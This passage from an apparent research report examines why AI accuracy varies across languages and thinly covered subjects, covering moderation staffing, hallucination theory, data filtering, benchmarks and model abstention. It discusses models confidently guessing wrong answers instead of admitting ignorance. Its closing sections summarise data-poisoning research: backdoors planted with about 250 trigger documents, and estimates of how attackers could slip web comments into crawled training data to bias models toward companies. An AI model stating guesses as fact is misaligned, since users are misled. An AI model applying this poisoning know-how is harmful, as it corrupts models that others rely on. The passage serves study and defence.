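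Their simulation gave a very different result. They assumed that a program would rank tweets by how hateful and how popular they were, and that X's reported moderators would check the highest-ranked ones. English, French and German users would then have seen noticeably less hate, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have stayed "effectively unmoderated". So the uneven staffing could have protected some users better than others, but Twitter enforced its rules so weakly that English speakers benefited little from their advantage in staffing. The comparison is imperfect because the staffing figures date from 2023, after a change of owner and large job cuts. Hateful tweets are also rare, so the audit could have missed modest differences between languages.

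A platform can report high accuracy even if its moderation misses most posts that break the rules. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use a common EU template. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' posts was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.15%, which would mean that it caught fewer than two in every thousand posts that broke the rules. Both figures can be correct if such posts are rare, because a system that flags almost nothing is then almost always right. YouTube also reported a recall of nearly 100% for advertisements, so it may have calculated recall in an unusual way.

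The template calls for accuracy figures in all 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram supplied them. X covered seven languages, while YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat gave figures by country. *Trading nuance for scale* points out that the DSA also does not require platforms to state the language of the posts they remove. Outsiders therefore cannot use these reports to calculate how much abuse each platform misses in each language.

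Revenue is also hard to separate from the other reasons a company might have for hiring moderators. A language with many speakers usually brings in more money and more complaints, and in Europe it is usually an official language as well. Arabic is an exception. Haj Taleb (2026) estimates that about five million people in the EU speak it, roughly ten times the population of Malta, but Maltese is an official EU language and Arabic is not. Comparing the staffing for the two languages could therefore show how much the legal duty matters. However, most platforms report moderators only for the official languages, so the comparison can't be made for them.

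### Whether disclosure changed staffing

X cut moderators and languages after reporting gaps in its coverage, which suggests that embarrassment did not push it to hire for the missing languages. Its second report, in 2024, showed almost 20% fewer moderators. Euronews (2024) lists Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish as the languages it dropped, which left seven EU languages. X said that automated tools were more effective than people. According to EUbusiness, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA on the largest platforms, cited the report when it asked X for internal documents about the cuts.

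TikTok's moderator count rose from 6,287 at the end of 2023 to 6,354 in the first half of 2024. Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, notes that it still had nobody dedicated to Maltese or Irish. It had reduced its English, French and German teams and added moderators who were not assigned to a language. For the first half of 2026, it reported 3,738 moderators for 189 million EU users, 64 more than in the previous report but 41% fewer than in 2024. Automated systems made 94.1% of its removals without human review, Social Media Today (2026) reports.

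Disclosure did not prevent large cuts, though it may have prevented larger ones. This is difficult to test because all the large platforms had to start reporting at about the same time, and outsiders had only leaked documents for earlier years. Later reports are also hard to compare. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube listed 6,024 moderators as not tied to any language, without explaining what those moderators did, and that X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

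Penalties might work better than publicity if companies expect to be fined. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which required platforms to remove illegal posts quickly, allowed fines of up to €50 million. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that X could prevent 80% of people's exposure to German hate speech for about $21 million a year, so moderation would be cheaper than the maximum fine. But German authorities fined platforms for faulty reporting and procedures, and Twitter removed no more hate in German than in languages without such a law.

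The law may still have been useful. Madio and Quinn cite an earlier study by Andres and Slivko, who found that tweets about sensitive subjects such as migration and religion became less hateful after the law took effect. People may have written fewer hateful posts even though the platform was no better at removing those that remained. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, €120 million against X, but this too was for breaking transparency rules. By mid-2026, no one had tested how a large fine for leaving illegal posts online would affect staffing.

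### From moderators to models

The main reason to be cautious about applying the staffing figures to AI is that the same language model serves speakers of many languages. An improvement paid for by English-speaking customers can also help Croatian speakers, whereas an hour a moderator spends reading Bulgarian does not.

The difference is shrinking because moderation now relies more on shared software. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company is starting to use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. Facebook has also used machine translation to let reviewers judge posts in languages they don't know. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* tested this by showing people Mandarin posts in the original and in English translation. English-speaking reviewers and native Mandarin speakers differed in how harmful they judged the posts to be. Sharing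 a system across languages can therefore extend protection but also introduce mistakes that only native speakers would notice.

In one respect, a small language is worse off with AI than on social media. The amount of moderation needed depends on the number of posts. Bulgarian's 92,000 tweets a day would need only two or three moderators if X staffed it at the same rate as English. But 500 good test questions cost about as much to write in Bulgarian as in Spanish, even though fewer people will benefit.

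Safety testing, in which people try to make a model give harmful or false answers, is one of the parts of AI development most like moderation, because someone has to write natural questions in each language and judge the replies. Protection can vary even within a single product. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) measured how often the safeguards in Microsoft's chatbot Copilot intervened when people asked about elections. They intervened most consistently in English, but for only 28% of the Dutch questions. The Dutch rate was 45% for questions about American elections and 25% for those about EU elections. The Netherlands is a wealthy market, so low revenue is not an obvious explanation. The researchers suggest missing data, technical oversights or unclear decisions by Microsoft.

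Incident response is also similar to content moderation. If a Croatian user reports that a chatbot has invented a voting rule, someone at the company has to understand the complaint and find out what the rule really is. The company needs that person available all year, even if complaints are rare. But while moderators have to remove each hateful post separately, correcting the model benefits everyone who uses it.

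A social media platform risks losing the author of every post it deletes, and the results of Liu and colleagues depend on this risk. An AI developer rarely loses a customer by dropping a web page from its training data, so their comparison of advertising and subscriptions is little guide to how carefully a developer will filter. Madio and Quinn's point about advertisers applies better to AI developers. A bank that uses a chatbot to answer its customers will worry about embarrassing mistakes, but mainly in the languages those customers speak and on the subjects they ask about.

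Like moderation, reviewing training data requires people who can read the language, but reviewers often need to know the subject too. A Bulgarian speaker can recognise a threat in Bulgarian without knowing the village it mentions, but knowing English is not enough to spot the mistake in the Weldborough article.

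## Accuracy on thinly covered subjects and whether it follows money

A language model can make errors about Weldborough even if nobody publishes a false page about it. Most of what has happened in the village never reached the web, and a model trained to imitate text tends to fill such gaps with something plausible. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calculated how often this must happen, and their formula has no term for money. A lucrative subject could suffer as much as an unprofitable one, so any test of whether accuracy follows money has to control for how much text exists on each subject.

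### Facts missing from the training text

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. They also asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it always answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

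Better reasoning fixes the counting error, but it can't supply the birthday, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary, and the year a village hotel opened is arbitrary in the same sense.

Their argument starts from an easier task than answering questions, which is telling true statements from false ones. For a base model, meaning one that has been through pretraining but not post-training, they prove that, apart from small corrections,

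error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate.

The misclassification rate comes from a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones. A model that knows nothing about the birthdays gets about half of these wrong. Doubling that gives an error rate near 100%, as expected when a model must pick one date out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing by using an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 40 of them are the only one of their species in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 40%. Similarly, if 40% of the factual statements in a domain's text give a fact that appears only once, about 40% of further questions of the same kind will concern facts that the text never mentions. Kalai and colleagues call the share of such statements the singleton rate.

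A high singleton rate is a problem mainly because it implies that many other facts are missing from the training data. A model can in principle memorise a fact it has seen only once, although a real model may fail to retain some of these facts.

If σ is the singleton rate and N is the number of statements, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ σ − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was a 70% chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, in which the model gives high-probability answers about as often as such answers occur in the text.

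Take two domains with birthday-like questions and δ = 0.01. In one, perhaps a well-documented area of law, 5% of statements are singletons. In the other, perhaps local history, 40% are. Treating each domain as a training set of its own gives these minimum error rates:

| Statements in the domain | Singleton rate 5% | Singleton rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.0% | 37.0% |
| 1 million | No guarantee | 26.7% |
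| 10,000 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The minimum is close to the singleton rate when there are plenty of statements, but with only 10,000 the correction for chance is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore applies to local history as a whole but not to Weldborough, which surely has far fewer than 10,000 statements on the web. This limit of the proof doesn't mean that models are any more accurate on small subjects.

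The theorem also assumes, in the model's favor, that the training text contains no mistakes, that each fact has only one possible wording, and that users ask about facts in the same proportions as the text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The assumptions would certainly fail for Weldborough, where a tourist is more likely to ask about bathing than about whatever the few existing pages describe.

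Calibration is the assumption that developers can change. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a badly calibrated model could predict text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Post-training can increase δ again. A model hallucinates when it states a plausible falsehood. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a list of known answers would never do this if it said "I don't know" to everything else. So hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

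An earlier version of the theorem helps explain why spillover does more for mathematics than for isolated facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic.

Developers can improve a model's accuracy on arbitrary facts by paying for the missing text. For example, commissioning a history of every Tasmanian village would give the model facts it could not otherwise have learned. Copying existing pages would lower the measured singleton rate but add no new facts.

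### What filters remove

Developers can also reduce already thin coverage when they filter web text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and compared the topics before and after applying two widely used quality filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext. FineWeb-Edu imitates a larger model's ratings of how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext looks for text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

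Each filter kept 29 billion tokens, or about 15%. If neither had favoured any topic, each would have kept about 15% of every one. The following estimates, calculated from the topic shares that Wettig and colleagues report, are very different:

| Topic | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|
| History | 57% | 20% |
| Science and technology | 56% | 30% |
| Religion | 25% | 17% |
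| Home and hobbies | 7% | 6% |
| Finance and business | 7% | 11% |
| Travel | 6% | 5% |
| Games | 3% | 23% |

FineWeb-Edu's filtering doesn't follow money. It kept a much smaller share of finance pages than of religion pages, and it kept most of the history pages. Whether it kept a page about Weldborough could depend on the topic, since an essay on the local tin mines would count as history and a note about where to swim would count as travel.

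Such losses matter most for facts that only a few pages mention. Suppose ten pages state a rule of an obscure card game, and a filter has a 3% chance of keeping each one. The chance that it keeps at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. At the 56% rate for science, the chance would be over 99.9%. These estimates are rough, because real pages about the same game resemble one another and may be kept or dropped together.

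Wettig and colleagues did not check how much of the discarded text was accurate, and much of it may have been worthless. But a retired player's plain list of rules can be correct without having an educational tone or sounding like GPT-4.

What counts as quality depends partly on the test. Wettig and colleagues used much the same method as Poolside, training 512 very small models to predict the best mixture of topics for each of two tests. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving, the best mixture had more than six times the usual share of science and technology and a fifth of the usual share of home and hobbies. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the best mixture had nearly three times the usual share of home and hobbies and about half the usual share of science.

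The FineWeb-Edu filter selects text similar to the mixture for MMLU and produces similar results. In a larger model, it raised the MMLU score from 30.3% to 34.3% but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0%. A filter can therefore improve a model on one kind of subject while making it slightly worse on another.

Wettig and colleagues repaired the damage by setting a quota for each topic and format, such as tutorials or news articles, and then using the filter to pick the best pages within each quota. HellaSwag rose to 62.5% and MMLU stayed almost the same, at 34.2%. But they chose the quotas to suit those two tests, so subjects that no test covers have the same disadvantage as in Poolside's mixture.

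### Thirty languages and the money behind them

Languages offer the best available test of whether accuracy follows money, because economists already measure the output of the countries that speak them. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, define a language's Linguistic Economic Footprint, or LEF, as

LEF(ℓ) = Σ GDP(c) × speakers(ℓ, c) / population(c),

where the sum covers every country c in which the language ℓ has official status. If 60% of people speak a language in a country with a GDP of $500 billion, and 90% speak it in another with a GDP of $20 billion, its footprint is $300 billion plus $18 billion, or $318 billion.

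*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2022), published months before the release of ChatGPT, weighted demand mainly by the number of speakers. On that basis, a language with 50 million poor speakers matters ten times as much as one with 5 million rich speakers. LEF can reverse that order, which is closer to how a company looking for customers would rank the two languages.

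LEF is still only a rough guide to revenue. It leaves out speakers who live where their language has no official status, such as Arabic speakers in the EU. It also counts people who speak a language but would normally use a chatbot in English. Nearly all Irish speakers also know English, so this probably inflates the figure for Irish, which is not among the three smallest footprints in the study.

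Hakimov and colleagues tested nine models in the 24 official EU languages and in Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were commercial. The other seven were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Each model played 14 games against itself. In one, it had to describe a word without using certain related words. In others, it had to negotiate how to divide items or find its way around a map described in text.

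A program checked whether the model followed the rules and how well it played. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of games the model finished multiplied by the quality of its play in those games. One AI model translated the games, another checked the translations, and native speakers reviewed six of the languages. The models played about 108,000 games.

Here are the scores of five of the models in five of the languages:

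| Language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 54.6 |
| Spanish | 85.2 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 57.8 | 45.1 |
| Latvian | 91.8 | 79.9 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 32.7 |
| Maltese | 92.0 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 64.3 | 12.3 |
| Irish | 84.9 | 76.3 | 40.5 | 37.8 | 19.3 |

The open-weight models fit the commercial explanation fairly well. Hakimov and colleagues compared the ranking of languages by footprint with their ranking by score, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.78 across the seven open-weight models, though only the two highest values were statistically significant. Each model scored lowest in either Irish or Maltese.

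The commercial models don't fit this pattern, with correlations of −0.13 and −0.02. GPT-5.4 did as well in the three languages with the smallest footprints (Maltese, Estonian and Latvian) as it did in English. Claude Opus 4.8 scored nearly nine points lower in Maltese than in English, but it did even worse in Spanish, which has hundreds of millions of speakers.

Open-weight scores also rose with the amount of public web text in a language, with a correlation of 0.72, while commercial scores showed almost no relation to it. Some of these languages have about ten thousand times as much of this text as others. Because rich countries also publish more, the open-weight results can't show whether a model did badly in Maltese for lack of money or for lack of text.

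There are exceptions among the open-weight models too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost as well in Maltese as in English. The nine models' average score was slightly higher in Serbian than in Spanish, although Serbian has a seventieth as much text. Serbian is very similar to Croatian, so text in one may improve models' performance in the other.

Small differences in these scores mean little because each model played only one round of games in each language. Hakimov and colleagues suspect that a few near-zero results came from faults in the software that reads the answers. GPT-5.4 scored 77.9 in Lithuanian and 91.8 in Latvian, a gap that is hard to explain by either money or text. But a single odd result would not make GPT-5.4 look equally good in all three of the smallest languages.

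The commercial models may have succeeded because their developers bought or produced Maltese text that isn't on the public web. The models may also be better at learning a language from little text, which would be spillover. Or Maltese may be worth more to a developer than its footprint suggests. EU citizens have a right to an answer from EU institutions in any of the treaty languages, so a company that hopes to sell to those institutions may need all 24. In that case, Maltese would be a small part of a lucrative domain rather than a neglected domain of its own.

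Hakimov and colleagues conclude that linguistic equality depends on effort "that market incentives do not reward", and recommend public funding and open data. Their claim about incentives is doubtful because, in their own results, the two models that came closest to equality were the ones sold by commercial developers. Public funding may still be worthwhile for open-weight models, or for governments that don't want to depend on a few American companies.

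The study also covers only languages with official status somewhere and omits most languages of Africa and South Asia. Its result for Maltese is a poor guide to how well GPT-5.4 would do in a language with no government translators.

### Paying more for the same answer

A model can score equally well in two languages and still cost more to use in one of them, because developers charge business customers by the token and split words into more tokens in some languages than in others. An English word takes about 1.4 tokens on average and a Maltese word about 3.0, so the same request can cost roughly twice as much in Maltese. Hakimov and colleagues found that all 29 other languages cost more than English with GPT-5.4. With Claude Opus 4.8, only Chinese was cheaper than English.

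Across all nine models, the median language other than English cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower. In Irish, the median model cost 2.2 times as much as in English and achieved 58% of its English score, so its score per dollar was roughly a quarter as high. Google's Gemma-4 was an exception, giving better value in twelve other languages than in English.

A developer chooses its list of tokens from common sequences of letters in its text, so a language with little text gets few tokens of its own. The developer could reserve more of the list for Maltese, but Hakimov and colleagues see no sign that any company has done this for all the EU languages. Commercial developers seem to have fixed their models' poor accuracy in small languages, but not the higher price of using the models in those languages.

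A high price could also discourage people from using the model in those languages. If fewer people use it in Maltese, the developer earns less from Maltese users and has less reason to improve the model's Maltese.

### From fluent Maltese to Maltese facts

A model could win all 14 games in Maltese without knowing when a particular village church was built. The games measure skill in using a language, which is more likely to transfer than knowledge of facts about a place.

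INCLUDE (Romanou and colleagues, 2025) tests regional knowledge, and MultiLoKo (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tests local knowledge in 31 languages. Both use questions from sources in each language rather than translations of an English test. Hakimov and colleagues criticise tests of this kind for measuring recall rather than conversation, though recall is what needs testing in neglected domains. They also object that the questions can leak into training data.

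Testing GPT-5.4 on both local facts and games in the same languages would be informative. If its knowledge of local facts were worse in languages with smaller economic footprints but its skill at games were not, then money or text would still matter for facts. If neither declined, the case against commercial incentives would be much weaker, at least for official European languages.

### Subjects within English

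AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, compares subjects instead of languages. Models answer from memory, with no search or other tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another model marks each answer as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Jackson and colleagues calculate three measures from these counts:

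accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. When the test came out in 2025, GPT-5 at high effort was correct on 39% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions and its index was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was correct slightly less often, at 36%, but it declined to answer more often and had the best index, 4.8.

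Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. Its revised question set leaves out questions that models had already mastered. Developers have become much better at teaching models obscure facts about law, medicine and business.

The leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis' rounded figures imply a rate of about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2, though rounding means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Fable 5.2 answers so many questions correctly that it is wrong on only about 12% of all questions, but when it can't answer correctly, it guesses more often than not.

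A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean a model is good, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knows little.

No single model led in every subject when the test came out. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. Differences in the companies' priorities or in their training text might explain this variation.

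These results are weak evidence on whether accuracy follows money. Artificial Analysis' chart of subjects compares models within each subject, so it can't show whether models know more about law than about the humanities. Even a full list of scores by subject would be misleading, because the question writers tested their drafts on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. If models knew law especially well, the writers would have had to find harder legal questions, which would hide much of the difference in the scores. All 42 topics were also chosen partly for their economic relevance, so they can't be compared with subjects that have none.

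A direct test would need questions on both lucrative and unprofitable subjects, written without looking at how well models answered them. For each subject d, researchers would also estimate the amount of text and the commercial value, then fit

accuracy(d) = α + β log text(d) + γ log value(d).

A clearly positive γ would mean that accuracy rose with commercial value even among equally well-documented subjects. Neither AA-Omniscience nor the study of 30 languages tests this. Commercial value would be the hardest part to measure, though total wages in related occupations might serve as a rough substitute.

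Such a test could still mislead. A developer might have bought a lot of text on tax law because the subject is lucrative, and the test would count that text towards β rather than γ. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring only text on the public web.

### Saying "I don't know"

Even without learning about neglected subjects, developers could do a lot for them by training models to abstain from answering when they lack reliable information. A tourist told that a chatbot has no reliable information about bathing at Weldborough may be disappointed but won't make a wasted trip.

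Kalai and colleagues blame the shortage of "I don't know" answers on how tests are usually graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". For a model that is only 5% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.05 points, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave some.

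They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline. The Omniscience Index takes away one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. That seems low for advice that might send someone on a long drive.

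One influential ranking has already adopted changes in grading. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%, which penalizes careless guessing. For a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, one more guess raises the combined score only if the model is more than about two-thirds sure.

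Models can also improve at this suddenly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of the improvement on the index therefore came from the model guessing less.

A lower hallucination rate prevents the most errors where coverage is thinnest. Suppose a model can correctly answer 950 of 1,000 questions in a well-documented domain and 600 of 1,000 in a thinly documented one. If it hallucinated answers to 57% of the remaining questions, it would give about 29 wrong answers in the first domain and 228 in the second. At a rate of 4%, it would give 2 and 16.

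These figures assume that the hallucination rate is the same in both domains, which may not be true. A model that learns a rule such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" on law and medicine could also apply it to village history, since the rule isn't specific to any subject. But the model's estimates of its own confidence may be less accurate on subjects that are rare in its training data. AA-Omniscience can't show whether the rates differ because all its topics are economically relevant. A simple check would be to ask about hot springs in several hundred villages that have none and count how often the model invents one.

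When models abstain, people who ask about neglected subjects are affected most. In the example above, the model with a 4% hallucination rate would leave up to 384 of the 1,000 questions in the thin domain unanswered, compared with at most 48 in the other domain. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their index. When the test came out, a model that refused to answer every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among 36 models.

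Developers may also hesitate to make their models admit ignorance more often. Customers notice at once when a chatbot declines to answer, but they may never notice a wrong date in the history of a village. If customers switch to a rival that always answers, honesty on obscure subjects could lose a developer more money than it brings in.

Abstention works only when the model has some sign that it might be wrong. A model could learn to abstain from questions about bathing at Weldborough if its training data had nothing on the subject, but after training on the tour company's article and nothing that contradicts it, the model might be highly confident that the springs exist.

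## How false text reaches training data and what it does there

Researchers study data poisoning by training a model on ordinary text mixed with planted text and measuring how its behaviour changes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a backdoor, however much ordinary text it was trained on. The backdoor depended on a rare phrase, so nothing else in the training text contradicted what the planted documents taught about it. The finding therefore doesn't imply that 250 false pages could teach a model that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which ordinary text contradicts.

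### What 250 documents did

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each set-up three times, producing 72 models.

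The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, to see whether the trigger made a model write gibberish. A rise of 50 already means visibly worse writing. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the text.

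Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that the new result may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. More training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor, as it slowly did in a further experiment where a trigger made a model switch from English to German.

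### True text as competition

Suppose the training text contains T true statements and F false ones on the same question, and a model simply reproduces those frequencies. It will then give the false answer with probability F/(T + F). The following counts are invented:

| What the planted text is about | True statements | False statements | Chance of the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meaningless trigger phrase | 0 | 250 | 100% |
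| A fact about one village | 10 | 250 | 96% |
| The capital of Australia | 100,000 | 250 | 0.2% |

If the developer trains on twenty times as much web text with the same 250 planted documents, the figure for the trigger stays at 100%, because the added text doesn't contain the trigger. The figure for the village falls to 56%, and the figure for the capital falls to about 0.01%. So a constant number of documents could be enough to plant a backdoor but not a false fact.

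Real models follow these frequencies only roughly. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Matching the frequencies would give the correct solutions a 50% share. The actual share fell from about 55% to about 43% when the wrong solutions followed a rule the models could learn. One false story repeated consistently may therefore do more damage than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

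Facts that a model already knows are harder to displace. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of models with up to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. When 50% were false, they gave it 27 to 33% of the time, well below the 50% that the formula predicts. The rate rose above 55% only when at least 90% of the statements were false. The models had presumably read the true versions many times in their original training, which the formula omits if it counts only the new text.

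### From a web comment to a training set

In these experiments the researchers put the false text directly into the training data. An outsider has to get it there through the web, past the crawler and the filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would make it. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

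P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To estimate the first factor, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 Common Crawl pages for signs of a comment system and found them on 3.4%. To estimate the second, they replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with test text, then ran a program that extracts readable text and discards menus and other clutter. About 72% of the test comments remained in the extracted text.

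The third factor comes from the public filters behind *Olmo 3*. Rules on things like length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a filter for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% passed all three. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, so the planted text made little difference. Some pages were probably removed only because they weren't in English, and the English filter would not protect a model whose developer wants text in every language.

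The estimate may be too high, because a site can have a comment section and still block automated posts or hold them for approval. Graf and colleagues could not measure how often this happens, because they posted nothing on live websites to avoid harming anyone. They also tested only one set of filters, and the large AI companies may use different crawlers and stricter or looser rules.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would be more than Wikipedia's share of the *Olmo 3* training data, which is 0.067%. Reaching 0.13% would require someone to attempt a comment on every page in the crawl. To get just 250 comments into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation.

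Even then, 250 comments might not be enough to create a backdoor. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, while the test comments averaged about 38 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. So 250 comments would contain about 3% as much planted text as 250 of those documents.

Some routes, such as automated advertisements, hardly work. Advertisements also place outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they usually load after the basic page, and Common Crawl saves only the basic page. Graf and colleagues found no advertising text in the crawled pages.

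### How much the comments changed a model

Graf and colleagues then trained models on comments that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They tested each model on new sentences that praised the favoured company, comparing the probability it assigned to each sentence with the probability it assigned when the company names were swapped. A neutral model would favour each company about half the time.

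In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose of comments raised the rate by 19.0 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from examples of requests and good replies, the increase was only 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, whereas the largest kept less than 15%. Little would remain in a commercial model if that trend continued, but it may not, because commercial models are far larger than any of these and go through different post-training.

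The highest dose was 0.1% of all training tokens. For the largest model, that is about 52 million tokens, or roughly a million comments of the length used in the filtering test. One hundredth of that dose still produced a shift of 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after it.

The results also allow a rough check on whether the share of planted text matters or its amount. The token counts below follow from the size of each model and the dose:

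| Model size (parameters) | Share of planted text | Planted tokens | Shift before instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The larger model was trained on eleven times as much ordinary text, presumably including about eleven times as much about these companies. Yet similar amounts of planted text shifted both models by similar amounts, whereas the formula F/(T + F) predicts a much weaker shift in the larger model. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the additional ordinary text. Or few ordinary pages may compare these companies directly, so neither model had much text to counter the planted claims. Model size and the amount of text changed together, so the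 experiment can't show which explanation is right.

### Whether neglected domains are easier to corrupt

If competing text protects a model, thinly documented domains should be the easiest to corrupt. Graf and colleagues make a similar argument about languages with little text online, where the same number of planted comments would make up a larger share, but they did not test it. Some official EU languages have thousands of times as much web text as others, so the difference in share could be very large. But if the amount of planted text matters more than its share, a small language would be easier to corrupt only on claims that few pages in any language contradict.

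Falsehoods may also spread between languages. When Churina and colleagues trained models on false English statements and then questioned them in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before the training. They adopted the planted answers less consistently than in English and gave more unclear answers. Someone who asks in a small language could therefore get worse answers because of false text written in another language.

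Two experiments suggest the opposite. In tests by Churina and colleagues, common and concrete facts shifted more than specialised or time-specific ones, even though all received the same treatment. The specialised facts, however, were the kind found in general-knowledge quizzes and chemistry textbooks, so they were far better documented than anything about Weldborough. The result does suggest that common facts are not automatically protected.

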